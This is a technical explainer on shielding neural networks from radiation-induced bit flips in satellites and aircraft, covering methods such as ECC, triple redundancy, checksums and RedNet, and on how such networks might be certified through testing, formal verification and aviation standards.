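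Radiation-hardened chips would have fewer upsets, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind ordinary chips. They may still be worth the cost for a satellite's most important functions. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, for example, use hardened versions of a small control processor and of the Versal chip. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that designers should decide function by function whether to use hardened parts or ordinary AI chips with added protection. It also proposes software that adjusts the protection to the risk at each point in the orbit, for example by checking memory more often where upsets are more likely.

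## How can a network be hardened against upsets, and at what cost?

Engineers often have to use ordinary chips because radiation-hardened ones have too little capacity. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* cites a widely used hardened satellite computer with 2 megabytes of memory. The landing network described earlier needs 9.9 megabytes for its weights alone. Ordinary chips need added protection. The oldest methods work for any program and protect every bit equally. Newer ones rely on a network's tolerance of small errors, so they often need fewer resources but leave more gaps in protection.

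### Repairing stored bits

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits that reveal which bit has flipped. Suppose a memory holds four data bits, a, b, c and d. It sets a check bit p so that the group a, b, d, p contains an even number of 1s, and sets check bits q and r in the same way for the groups a, c, d, q and b, c, d, r. If b flips, the groups with p and r become odd and the group with q stays even. Only b belongs to both odd groups but not to the even one, so the memory can flip it back.

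If b and c both flip, the groups with p and q become odd, just as they do when only a flips. The memory would then change a and create a third error. One more check bit, covering the whole word, prevents this by showing whether the number of flips is odd or even. The resulting code, called SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), corrects one flip and reports two. Three flips can still look like one, and the memory then flips a correct bit.

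The standard error-correcting code (ECC) adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5 percent. The overhead is higher for shorter words. Correcting one flip in each byte takes 5 extra bits per byte, or 62.5 percent. Many cheap satellite computers have no ECC because the memory, the processor and the circuit board must all support it.

Interleaving helps against multi-bit upsets by placing neighbouring memory cells in different words. If any four neighbouring cells belong to four different words, a particle that flips four adjacent bits causes only one flip per word, and the error-correcting code can repair them all.

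ECC often corrects a number as the chip reads it but leaves the flipped bit in memory, where a later flip in the same word would defeat the code. Scrubbing prevents this by regularly reading every word, correcting it and writing it back. If u is the number of flips per bit per day, T the number of days between scrubs and N the number of 72-bit words, the expected number of words with two independent flips per day is about

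D = N (72u)² T / 2

Instruments on the JASON-2 satellite recorded about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ flips per bit per day. At that rate, the landing network's weights would collect about 38 flips a day, but with one scrub a day, two flips would land in the same word only about once in four years. During an extreme solar event in geostationary orbit, the rate can reach 10⁻² flips per bit per day, according to *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026). Scrubbing once a minute would then leave about 220 double errors a day, and scrubbing once a second would leave about four.

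Reloading the weights from a clean copy is simpler and removes any number of bit flips, including those ECC cannot correct. However, the copy must be undamaged by radiation, and reloading does not correct errors in the processor's logic.

### Computing everything three times

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs the same calculation on three channels and takes the majority result. If each channel fails with probability p, exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. The chance that the majority is wrong is therefore

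3p² − 2p³

For p = 10⁻³, the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times lower than for a single channel. But the formula assumes independent failures, and a shared cause can make all three channels fail, just as ice can block three pitot tubes. For example, three processors that read the same flipped weight will produce the same wrong output, so TMR needs ECC or a separate copy of the weights for each channel.

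TMR also depends on repair. Suppose each channel fails with probability 10⁻³ per hour and stays broken. After 1,000 hours, the chance that a single channel has failed is 63 percent, and the chance that at least two of three have failed is 69 percent, so the extra hardware makes the system slightly less reliable. If a restart repairs any failed channel every hour, the chance of a wrong majority during the 1,000 hours is about 0.3 percent.

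Triple redundancy requires three times the hardware or three times the computing time. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* describes a 12-core processor that can regroup its cores while running. It performs 1,160 million operations per second with independent cores, 617 million with cores in pairs and 414 million with cores in threes. After an error in triple mode, software restores the faulty core in 363 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond. Extra circuits cut this to 24 cycles but raise the added chip area from 1.3 to 9.4 percent.

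Using cores in pairs takes less hardware than using them in threes, but if the two results differ, the chip cannot determine which is wrong and has to repeat the calculation. For a camera network that processes ten images a second, repeating one image takes a tenth of a second, a delay that a navigation filter can easily bridge.

### Checking a matrix product

Checksums can catch many arithmetic errors without repeating the work. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying matrices. If one row of a matrix is the sum of the other rows, its result must equal the sum of theirs. Take a layer with two rows of weights and the input (5, 6):

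| Row | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 |
| Second | (3, 4) | 3×5 + 4×6 = 39 |
| Checksum: first + second | (4, 6) | 4×5 + 6×6 = 56 |
| Weighted checksum: first + 2 × second | (7, 10) | 7×5 + 10×6 = 95 |

Suppose a particle changes the second result from 39 to 47. The two results now add up to 64 instead of 56, an error of 8. The plain checksum cannot locate the error, because an error of 8 in the first result would give the same total. The weighted sum is now 17 + 2×47 = 111, which is 16 more than 95. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, the number of the faulty row, and subtracting 8 from 47 restores the correct result.

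The two checksum rows increase the number of multiplications by only about 1.6 percent in a layer with 128 rows. Tedeschi and colleagues describe a network called Darknet that spent about 67 percent of its time on matrix multiplication. To protect it, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues replaced the last row and column of the input matrices with checksums, which kept the matrices the same size but slightly lowered the network's accuracy.

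The correction works only for a single wrong result. In a layer with three rows, equal errors in rows 1 and 3 give a ratio of 2, and the software would wrongly change row 2. Repeating the calculation is safer when one fault may have damaged a whole block of values, as in the beam tests of Google's chips. In floating-point networks, the check must also allow for rounding, so it misses small errors. The check must run before ReLU, because replacing negative values with zero changes the totals.

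The check misses some errors. If the input changes from (5, 6) to (5, 7) before the multiplication begins, the results are 19 and 43, and their sum matches the checksum of 62. The check also misses a flipped weight if the software calculates the checksum row from the damaged weights, but the error is detected if engineers calculated that row before launch and stored it safely. If the weight 4 becomes 5 and the input is still (5, 6), the second result is 45, and the total of 62 no longer matches the stored row's 56. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) warn that checksum methods mainly protect calculations and do not necessarily cover damaged weights.

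### Limiting errors inside the network

Clipping reduces large errors but doesn't correct them. Engineers run the undamaged network on many inputs and record the highest activation in each layer. During operation, the software replaces any higher value with that limit or with zero. For example, if a layer's highest recorded activation is 6 and a flipped exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the software replaces the corrupted value with 6 or 0. This takes only one comparison per activation.

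Clipping suits a classifier because only the order of its scores decides the answer. Suppose a layer has a limit of 6, and an unusual but undamaged image produces an activation of 9 for "runway" and 4 for "road". Clipping reduces the 9 to 6, and the answer is still "runway". If another network uses an activation of 9 to represent a distance of 900 metres, the same clipping changes its answer to 600 metres. Ma and Bloom relate this difference to training, which tends to draw a classifier's internal values for each class towards a common pattern but produces no such patterns in networks that output a quantity.

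Clipping also helps much less in 8-bit networks, because their number format already prevents enormous values. Ma and Bloom compared protections on six such networks, each of which estimates a quantity. They measured how far the error rose above that of the best undamaged network, over a wide range of flip counts. Clipping reduced this excess error by an average of 2 percent.

RedNet, the method proposed in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, goes further by replacing ReLU with

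f(x) = ln(x + 1) if 0 < x ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise

where θ is a limit that engineers set for each layer. Suppose θ is 50 and a fault changes an input from 3 to 30. ReLU would pass on an error of 27, but this function passes on an error of only about 2. A fault that raises the input to 1,000 gives zero.

RedNet also adds small classifiers between the layers, or small detectors if the task is object detection. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the later layers, so errors in those layers cannot affect the result. But damage to an early layer could produce a confident wrong answer, which the network would then return.

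The team flipped 100, 200 or 500 bits at a time in the memory of five networks that process satellite images, and ran each test 500 times. It counted a run as a failure if accuracy fell by 10 percent. With 500 flips, the four unprotected image classifiers each failed in more than 10 percent of runs, at least one of them in more than 20 percent, while the RedNet versions never failed. At the JASON-2 rate, a 40-megabyte program would collect 500 flips in about three days without being reloaded.

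The effect of bit flips depends on their location as well as their number. Sensitive bits were concentrated in the first few layers and some middle ones. One unprotected classifier failed in 93 percent of runs when the team put 100 flips into a sensitive area. Ordinary clipping did not prevent such failures.

RedNet can save time because many images leave the network early. On a ground copy of the computer aboard China's Chaohu-1 satellite, it raised one classifier's speed by 8.4 percent, from 95.8 to 103.9 megabits per second, with no loss of accuracy. That was just enough to keep up with a camera that produces at least 100 megabits per second. A lower confidence threshold increased the gain to 29.6 percent but reduced accuracy from 94 to 79.4 percent.

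The bit flips came from an emulator, not from exposing the satellite computer to a particle beam. RedNet does not repair the weights or protect the operating system or the chip's control logic. It also requires training a new network, which is a drawback if engineers have already tested the old one thoroughly.

### Training with injected faults

Fault-aware training makes a network less dependent on any single weight. In each training step, the software processes the same example with intact weights and with damaged ones, then adjusts the weights to bring both answers closer to the correct one. Ma and Bloom, for example, zero a quarter of each unit's inputs or reverse the signs of 15 percent of its weights.

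The trained network needs no extra storage or computing in use, but training takes longer, and the network may become less accurate when no bits have flipped. The faults in training have to resemble those in use but need not match them exactly. When Ma and Bloom replaced their simplified faults with realistic 8-bit flips of similar severity, the average excess error changed by only about 3 percent.

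Fault-aware training has had at least one beam test, which Gambardella and colleagues ran on quantized networks in 2022. It doesn't help when the processor crashes, because changing the network's weights can't restart the processor.

### Redundancy only where or when it matters

Engineers can reduce the overhead of ECC or TMR by protecting only the most sensitive parts of a network. They first inject faults to find the layers where bit flips often change the answer, then triplicate only those layers. They also need to inject faults again to check the protected version. Libano and colleagues have tested selective TMR with both fault injection and neutron irradiation, on networks running on reconfigurable chips.

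The choice of which parts to protect can become outdated if a satellite receives new weights after launch, because its sensitive layers may change while the extra circuits stay where they are. Protecting only the top bit of each weight, the sign bit, is simpler, but Ma and Bloom found that the benefit depends on the number of flips. Applying SECDED to the sign bits alone increased storage by 1.6 percent. At low flip counts, it cut the median excess error by 36 percent, compared with 51 percent for SECDED on every bit. Over the full range of flip counts, protecting the sign bits gave no benefit, and protecting every bit gave hardly any.

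Safe-NEureka, the AI processor designed by Tedeschi and colleagues, switches redundancy on and off instead. Its 4-by-4 grid of computing units is divided into halves. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of an image. In redundancy mode, both process the same part, one clock cycle apart, so that a brief disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. The processor then compares the results before storing them and repeats the calculation if they differ. ECC protects its memory and data connections in both modes, and TMR protects its small controller.

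Tedeschi and colleagues tested the circuit in a detailed simulation, injecting 100,000 faults per test. In the original, unprotected design, 6.5 to 7.6 percent of faults led to a wrong result, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 percent in redundancy mode. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the circuits that take the majority vote or apply the ECC, and a few made the chip hang.

| Compared with the unprotected chip | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
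|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 15% more | 15% more |
| Work per second | 5% less | 48% less |
| Work per unit of energy | 11% less | 53% less |

The work and energy figures are for one typical image-processing layer. Repeating a small part of the calculation takes at least 90 clock cycles (0.18 microseconds), depending on the layer. The chip kept nearly its full speed at up to about 100,000 faults per second. Ordinary orbits produce far fewer faults, so the practical advantage is the short, predictable delay after an error.

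The design has been tested only by injecting faults, one per run, so its response to several simultaneous flips is uncertain. Both halves also receive the same weights, so if an error corrupts a weight after the ECC check but before the chip copies it to both halves, both could produce the same wrong result. In performance mode, the chip does not duplicate the arithmetic to check it.

### Recognising a wrong answer from its scores

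ESupNNet adds a small network that examines the scores a classifier gives to all its classes. In one example, a flipped bit made a classifier label a handwritten 5 as a 7. The classifier usually gave "6" the lowest score when the image was a real 7, but here "6" was among the highest-scoring classes. The added network can learn to recognise such implausible patterns without any change to the classifier.

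Cano-Páez and colleagues trained these supervising networks on the scores of intact and damaged classifiers. They tested five classifiers by flipping bits in software. The supervising networks increased the number of weights by 0.3 to 1.1 percent. They correctly identified 90 to 96 percent of answers as right or wrong, but missed 4.6 to 8.6 percent of the errors and flagged 2.6 to 12 percent of correct answers as errors.

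At ten images a second, even the lowest of these false-alarm rates would produce about 15 alarms a minute. The software could reload the weights after each alarm and process the image again. If the new answer is the same, the alarm was probably false. Each reload takes time, which would be tolerable when sorting photographs but awkward during a landing.

The test left out images that the undamaged classifiers got wrong, which for one classifier is about 19 percent of its usual test images. The scores for these images may look as implausible as those caused by a flipped bit, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

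ESupNNet detects errors but does not correct them, and the evidence for it comes only from fault injection. It examines the pattern of a network's class scores, so it cannot check a network that outputs only a distance or an airspeed.

### Repairing weights without a spare copy

Ma and Bloom's Projection Healing is meant for networks that output a quantity. It trains a network so that the weights in each row follow a smooth pattern, which makes a damaged weight stand out. Suppose part of a row should be 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, and a flipped sign bit turns the 14 into −114. The neighbouring weights suggest that the correct value is about 14. Real rows are less regular, but the units within a layer can be in any order, so training can arrange them to suit the method.

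The repair has four steps:

1. The software approximates the row t by a sum of up to 32 fixed cosine waves. It can recalculate the waves from a formula, so radiation cannot permanently damage them.
2. It compares each weight with the approximation t̂ and calculates s = (t − t̂)² / max(|t|)². A high s marks a suspicious weight.
3. It sets the suspicious weights close to zero and approximates the row again, so that they hardly affect the result.
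4. It replaces only the suspicious weights with values from the new approximation.

The software applies the same procedure to each layer's sums, where the effects of missed errors may become visible.

Ma and Bloom tested the method by injecting bit flips into six small networks, with 18,000 to 70,000 weights, that predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. They measured how many flips each network could accumulate before its median error rose by a given amount. That number determines the scrub interval, the longest time the weights can go between reloads. The figures below are medians over the six networks, relative to unprotected memory.

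| Permitted increase in error | Standard ECC with interleaving | Projection Healing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times longer | 2.04 times longer |
| 10% | 1.43 times longer | 2.06 times longer |
| 50% | 1.07 times longer | 1.96 times longer |

These results assume that 33 percent of upsets flip more than one bit. When Ma and Bloom reduced this to 10 percent, Projection Healing's interval at 5 percent extra error was a quarter shorter than ECC's. The simulated upsets also defeat interleaving more often than real ones probably would. Even at 33 percent, ECC did better at low flip counts, and regular scrubbing keeps the flip count low.

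These tests use very high flip counts. Without a reload, one of the more sensitive networks would take 1.7 years in low Earth orbit to reach 5 percent extra error, or 6 years with Projection Healing. A satellite that can reload its weights every day therefore gains little from the method. The thresholds are based on median errors, so they do not show how often a few flips cause a much larger error.

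The method needs no extra permanent storage, whereas standard ECC adds 12.5 percent, but it multiplies the arithmetic by about 2.5 to 3.4 when the networks process one input at a time and repair their weights every 256 inputs. The special training also raised the error of undamaged networks by a median of 0.3 percent and at most 11.8 percent. Engineers cannot add the repair to an existing network, because it does more harm than good without the smooth patterns.

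Most of the weights it repairs have a flipped sign bit. It rarely detects flips in the next bit, which cause almost a third of the damage from single flips. The tests also did not use a particle beam or include faults in activations and in the scale factors that convert 8-bit weights to their real values.

### Which protection for which mission?

For an aircraft landing by camera, ECC and the pre-approach reload suggested earlier would deal with most memory errors. The remaining risk comes mainly from the processor and its control logic. An aircraft has enough power for two or three processors, and comparing their position estimates would catch errors that clipping would miss. Ma and Bloom consider their method, Projection Healing, unnecessary at airliner altitude because they estimate that only about 4 in 10 million bits flip there during 10,000 hours.

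A satellite that sorts photographs can tolerate occasional mistakes but may have little spare power. It could reload its weights between batches, use a timer to restart a frozen computer, and add clipping or RedNet if engineers can retrain the network. If the memory has no ECC, the satellite could keep three copies of the weights in permanent storage and take a majority vote on each bit when it reloads them. For a 9.9-megabyte network, the copies take up about 30 megabytes, a much smaller burden than running the network three times.

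A switchable design like Safe-NEureka is well suited to a spacecraft that has to approach another but has other work during the rest of its mission. The spacecraft could process images at nearly full speed for months and use redundancy mode only for the approach, when it has to avoid an error in its estimated position at close range. It would still need a way to back off safely if the processor stopped.

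Projection Healing is most useful on a long mission with plenty of computing power but no ECC and no reliable way to reload the weights. Few designers should choose such a setup, because a protected copy of a small network takes little storage.

In an orbital data centre, running every calculation twice would halve the useful output of hardware that is expensive to launch. ECC for the memory and checksums for the matrix products would reduce output far less. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, two checksum rows increase the number of multiplications by about 0.05 percent. When a check fails, the processor can repeat that product before the error spreads to other processors. This matters most when many processors are training one network together.

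## How can anyone show that such a network is safe enough to fly?

These protections leave some errors uncorrected, so a manufacturer also has to show that those errors are rare enough. Flying many landing approaches and counting the failures can support only fairly modest safety claims.

### How far testing can go

If each approach fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a team needs enough successes that such a run would occur at most 5 percent of the time at that rate:

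(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 approaches, the team therefore needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure. If one approach fails, the team needs about 4,740 in total.

For failures that could destroy a large airliner, engineers usually aim for fewer than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, would need 137 years to fly that long, and the testing would have to start again for each new version of the network.

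The formula also assumes that the approaches are independent. Suppose a team flies 30 approaches on each of 100 days, and each day's weather determines whether all 30 succeed or all 30 fail. The team then has 100 independent results instead of 3,000, and these support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 percent. Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If 1 percent of the approaches are in fog, 3,000 successes include only about 30 in fog, and the failure rate in fog could still be almost 10 percent.

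Manufacturers don't test conventional software for 3 billion hours either. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code and test whether the code meets it. For critical software, they also check that the tests have run every branch of the code. A network has no branch for fog for an engineer to inspect, and it performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so a single image can run almost all of the code. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, attribute the shortcomings of existing standards to the shift from written requirements to data.

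A backup can make the target easier to test. If the network fails once in 100,000 hours and the backup fails to take over in one of 10,000 such cases, both fail together once in a billion hours. Testing the two rates separately takes about 300,000 hours and 30,000 simulated handovers. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the network has failed, which may not be true in fog because fog can disable both.

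### Dividing up the conditions

Engineers can make better use of a limited number of tests by dividing the operational design domain into conditions. Suppose they test 3,000 approaches in clear air, 3,000 in haze and 3,000 in fog, and see no failures. Each result supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in that condition. If all three bounds hold, the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000 however often each kind of weather occurs.

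Five bands of visibility, four levels of light, three runway surfaces, three bands of crosswind and four styles of runway marking make 720 combinations. Flying 3,000 approaches for each would take 2.16 million approaches. A much smaller set of tests can include every pair of values, such as the lowest visibility with the strongest crosswind. This takes at least 20 approaches, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when a wet runway, a low sun and a crosswind are combined.

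The same grid shows gaps in the training and test data. In LARD, for example, every combination with fog is empty. The number of images in a combination can also overstate how well it is covered, because a thousand frames from one foggy approach show only one bank of fog at one airport.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator can run far more approaches than a test aircraft, and software can choose the next conditions based on earlier results. For example, the software might record the smallest distance between the aircraft and the edge of its permitted path. If reducing visibility from 4 to 3 kilometres cuts that margin from 12 to 8 metres, and a crosswind cuts it to 3, the software tries lower visibility and stronger wind. If one in 10,000 combinations of conditions causes a failure, random testing needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A guided search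 can need far fewer, as long as the margin shrinks gradually as conditions approach a failure.

The TaxiNet study described earlier used a search of this kind. The University of Illinois thesis *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* presents a simulation in which a network estimates the aircraft's pose from images and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Researchers can use its end-to-end runs to map the conditions in which landing is safe.

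A guided search tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real flights, so the fraction of its tests that fail isn't the failure rate to expect in real flights. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common the conditions are. If 50 of 5,000 simulated approaches in fog fail, and 1 percent of real approaches take place in fog, about one in 10,000 real approaches should fail in fog.

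Another method, subset simulation, estimates the rate of rare failures in stages. The software first finds the margin that only one run in ten falls below. It then varies the conditions of those runs slightly and finds the margin that one in ten of the new runs falls below. If the fourth stage reaches zero margin, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes about 4,000 runs. The same number of ordinary random runs would probably produce no failures.

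Both estimates describe failures in the simulator. Their accuracy depends on how realistic its fog and camera model are, and on whether its assumptions about how often each condition occurs are correct.

### Proving a bound for every input

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

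h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The second unit, h₂, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the limits proves that y is between 0.4 and 0.8.

This bound is correct but too wide, because it combines the highest h₁, at x = 0.6, with the highest h₂, at x = 0.4. An exact method splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on. Below that point y equals 1 − x, and above it y equals x, so the output lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

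If a safety rule required y to stay below 0.7, only the exact method would confirm it, not the quick one. But each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical exact solvers rule out most cases early but still become too slow for large networks.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known application of these methods in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises turns when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a huge number of encounters and stored a score for each possible advisory in a table.

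The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even a version about 180 times smaller exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of working memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table. In an early version, each network had 300 ReLU units and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft.

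In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an exact solver, and applied it to ten properties of these networks. One property required the network to advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The solver searches for an input that meets those conditions but produces different advice. It either finds one, which gives engineers an example of the fault, or proves that none exists, which means the property holds for every such input.

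One correct advisory doesn't guarantee a safe encounter, because the aircraft moves and the network then gives new advice. Later work therefore used simplified versions of the system to calculate every position that two aircraft could reach under a sequence of advisories. Other researchers checked whether the networks gave the same advice as the table. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison that found no tool could both give a definite answer in every case and handle large networks.

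ACAS Xu is unusually easy to verify because its networks have only a handful of inputs and the table provides a correct answer for each encounter. By contrast, a network that locates a runway in a greyscale image of 640 by 640 pixels has 409,600 inputs, and no table lists the correct runway position for every possible image.

### Safety nets: storing the network's mistakes

With a safety net, the network doesn't have to be perfect. Engineers run the trained network on every entry in the table and list the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the current encounter isn't on it.

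Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the method for ACAS Xu in 2021. They divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Christensen and colleagues instead tested individual points in two simplified, publicly available systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs or descents.

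| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of exception list | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

Both systems would fit in current flight computers. Each answer took less than 60 microseconds on a desktop computer, and the aircraft needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the second system from 223 to about 20 MiB.

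The team trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is reasonable because the networks only have to memorise a finite table, though it would be a serious mistake for a runway detector. EASA asks developers to set an upper bound on how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on its training data. For inputs in the table, that difference is zero because the networks were trained on all of them.

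The guarantee covers only the points in the table. In the turning system, directions are 9 degrees apart, and the software rounds each real direction to the nearest one. Rounding can therefore shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a range of 13,000 feet misplaces the other aircraft by about 1,000 feet. The original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring points instead of rounding. The 2021 method proves agreement throughout each box, so its guarantee isn't limited to the table's points.

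The simplified turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the full standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that, at a similar spacing, each part of the full turning system would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in theirs. They therefore present the sizes as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for a certified product.

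Radiation can also undermine the guarantee. The exception list contains the mistakes of the undamaged network, so a flipped weight can cause mistakes that aren't on it. Radiation can flip bits in the list too. If the larger system used memory as sensitive as the PolarFire's and had no ECC, a bit would flip about once every six hours at 40,000 feet, almost always in the list.

### A proof that starts from an image

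Camera networks need a different approach because nobody can list all possible images. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, limit the problem to a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers describe the object as a set of polygons.
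2. A geometric model calculates the black-and-white image that an ideal camera would record from any given pose. The model resembles a neural network, but its numbers come from the camera's specifications and the object's shape, so it needs no training.
3. Engineers use these images to train a second network that estimates the camera's pose.
4. The certification procedure gives a limit ε on the difference between the true pose ξ and the estimate ξ̂:

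‖ξ − ξ̂‖ ≤ ε

The limit applies to every pose in a chosen region, including poses absent from the training data. Santa Cruz and colleagues also developed a detector for scenes that contain other objects. In tests with an event camera, the estimated pose relative to a traffic sign stayed within the certified limit.

The whole object must be visible, the real image must differ from the ideal one by no more than a set amount, and any two poses that produce the same image must be close together. For example, a plain rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so the region of poses must exclude one of those orientations. A distant runway can also keep the same width in pixels when the camera moves several hundred metres, so no proof can give a tight limit on distance from that width alone.

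Fog can violate the first two conditions by hiding the far end of a runway. The proof also starts from a black-and-white image, so it doesn't cover mistakes in separating white markings from wet, shining asphalt. The conditions of the three kinds of proof compare as follows.

| | ACAS Xu properties | Safety net | Pose from a flat object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every value in a stated range | Every point in the table | Every pose in a stated region |
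| Weather | Not an input | Not an input | Object fully visible, with limited image errors |
| Sensors | Covered only if the measured values stay in range and are correct | Correct position, direction and speed | Calibrated camera with known properties |
| Computer | No faults | No faults | No faults |

Even without radiation, a proof may not hold for the network as it runs on the aircraft. If engineers convert the network's weights to 8-bit integers after the proof, they have changed the network and must verify it again. Small differences in rounding between the verification software and the flight computer can also invalidate the proof when a result is very close to its limit.

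### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Most official documents on neural networks in aviation are guidance or proposals. These are the main ones, together with EASA's memorandum on radiation and a European handbook for space software.

| Document | Version and date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Machine learning that assists or cooperates with people |
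| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026, comments due by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Forthcoming in mid-2026 | Joint US and European industry standard for developing AI systems |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published July 2024 | Plan for developing safety methods |
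| EASA CM-AS-004 | Issue 01, January 2018 | Single-event effects in aircraft |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | Public-review draft, May 2023 | Machine learning in space software |

EASA's concept paper extends the usual V-shaped development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through matching tests. It adds a second descent and ascent for the data and training, which turns the V into a W. In EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), engineers check the data and the trained network first, then convert the network for the flight computer and check it again there. The second check matters because quantization or a different processor can change the network's outputs.

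EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators and suggested they ask whether test evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how an operator would notice declining performance or a change in the data after the system enters service. The required effort depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. A display that shows a pilot the runway would need less evidence than a system that lands the aircraft without a pilot.

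The proposed Issue 03 is the first version to address reinforcement learning, which several of the flight controllers described earlier use. EASA (2026) says it also covers operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent. The binding rules follow a separate process. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow NPA 2025-07 in 2026, and in September AVweb described the agency as moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

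The FAA's roadmap distinguishes between AI that stops learning before it enters service and AI that continues to learn in use. A fixed runway detector belongs to the first group. Neural-Fly is harder to place, because its network stays fixed in flight while a few coefficients adapt. ARP6983/ED-324 could give manufacturers a more detailed process, but Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

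Existing standards can support some less critical uses. Aircraft software has five assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that a network that reads runway signs can meet the conventional requirements up to level C. They argue that standard methods are insufficient for levels A and B.

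The *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023) from ECSS, the body that writes European space standards, has a similar limit, as it covers all software except Category A, the most critical. Its draft includes guidance on data, training and robustness, and on a "safety cage", a form of runtime monitor. As a handbook, it supports the ECSS standards but doesn't add requirements to them.

### What they ask about radiation

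EASA deals with radiation in aircraft through a separate memorandum, CM-AS-004, *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2018). It gives certification considerations and a method for showing that the effects on a system are acceptable, and it applies to aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* (2025) still listed it as final in December 2025.

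EASA's bulletin *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021) names autopilots, navigation and electronic flight controls among the systems at risk. It recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers address single-event effects in each system and check that the consequences for the whole aircraft are acceptable. It also warns that a fault may not reappear when technicians test the equipment, so they may record that they found nothing wrong.

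For one conventional aircraft system with several redundant channels, EASA also required protection in the software, according to an engineer's account published by SCSC, a British club for safety engineers. The team therefore kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit reversed. If one copy changed, the software restored it from the others.

*Comparative Analysis of the Aeronautical Certification Process* describes certification against radio waves and other non-ionizing radiation as mature, and certification against ionizing radiation as recent and still under discussion. Predicted upset rates can also be wrong by a factor of 10, according to a European space standard reproduced in SPENVIS's *Single event effects*. If a beam test and an orbital model predict one upset a month, the designers should therefore check that the spacecraft could survive one every three days.

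### Fog and a flipped bit on the same approach

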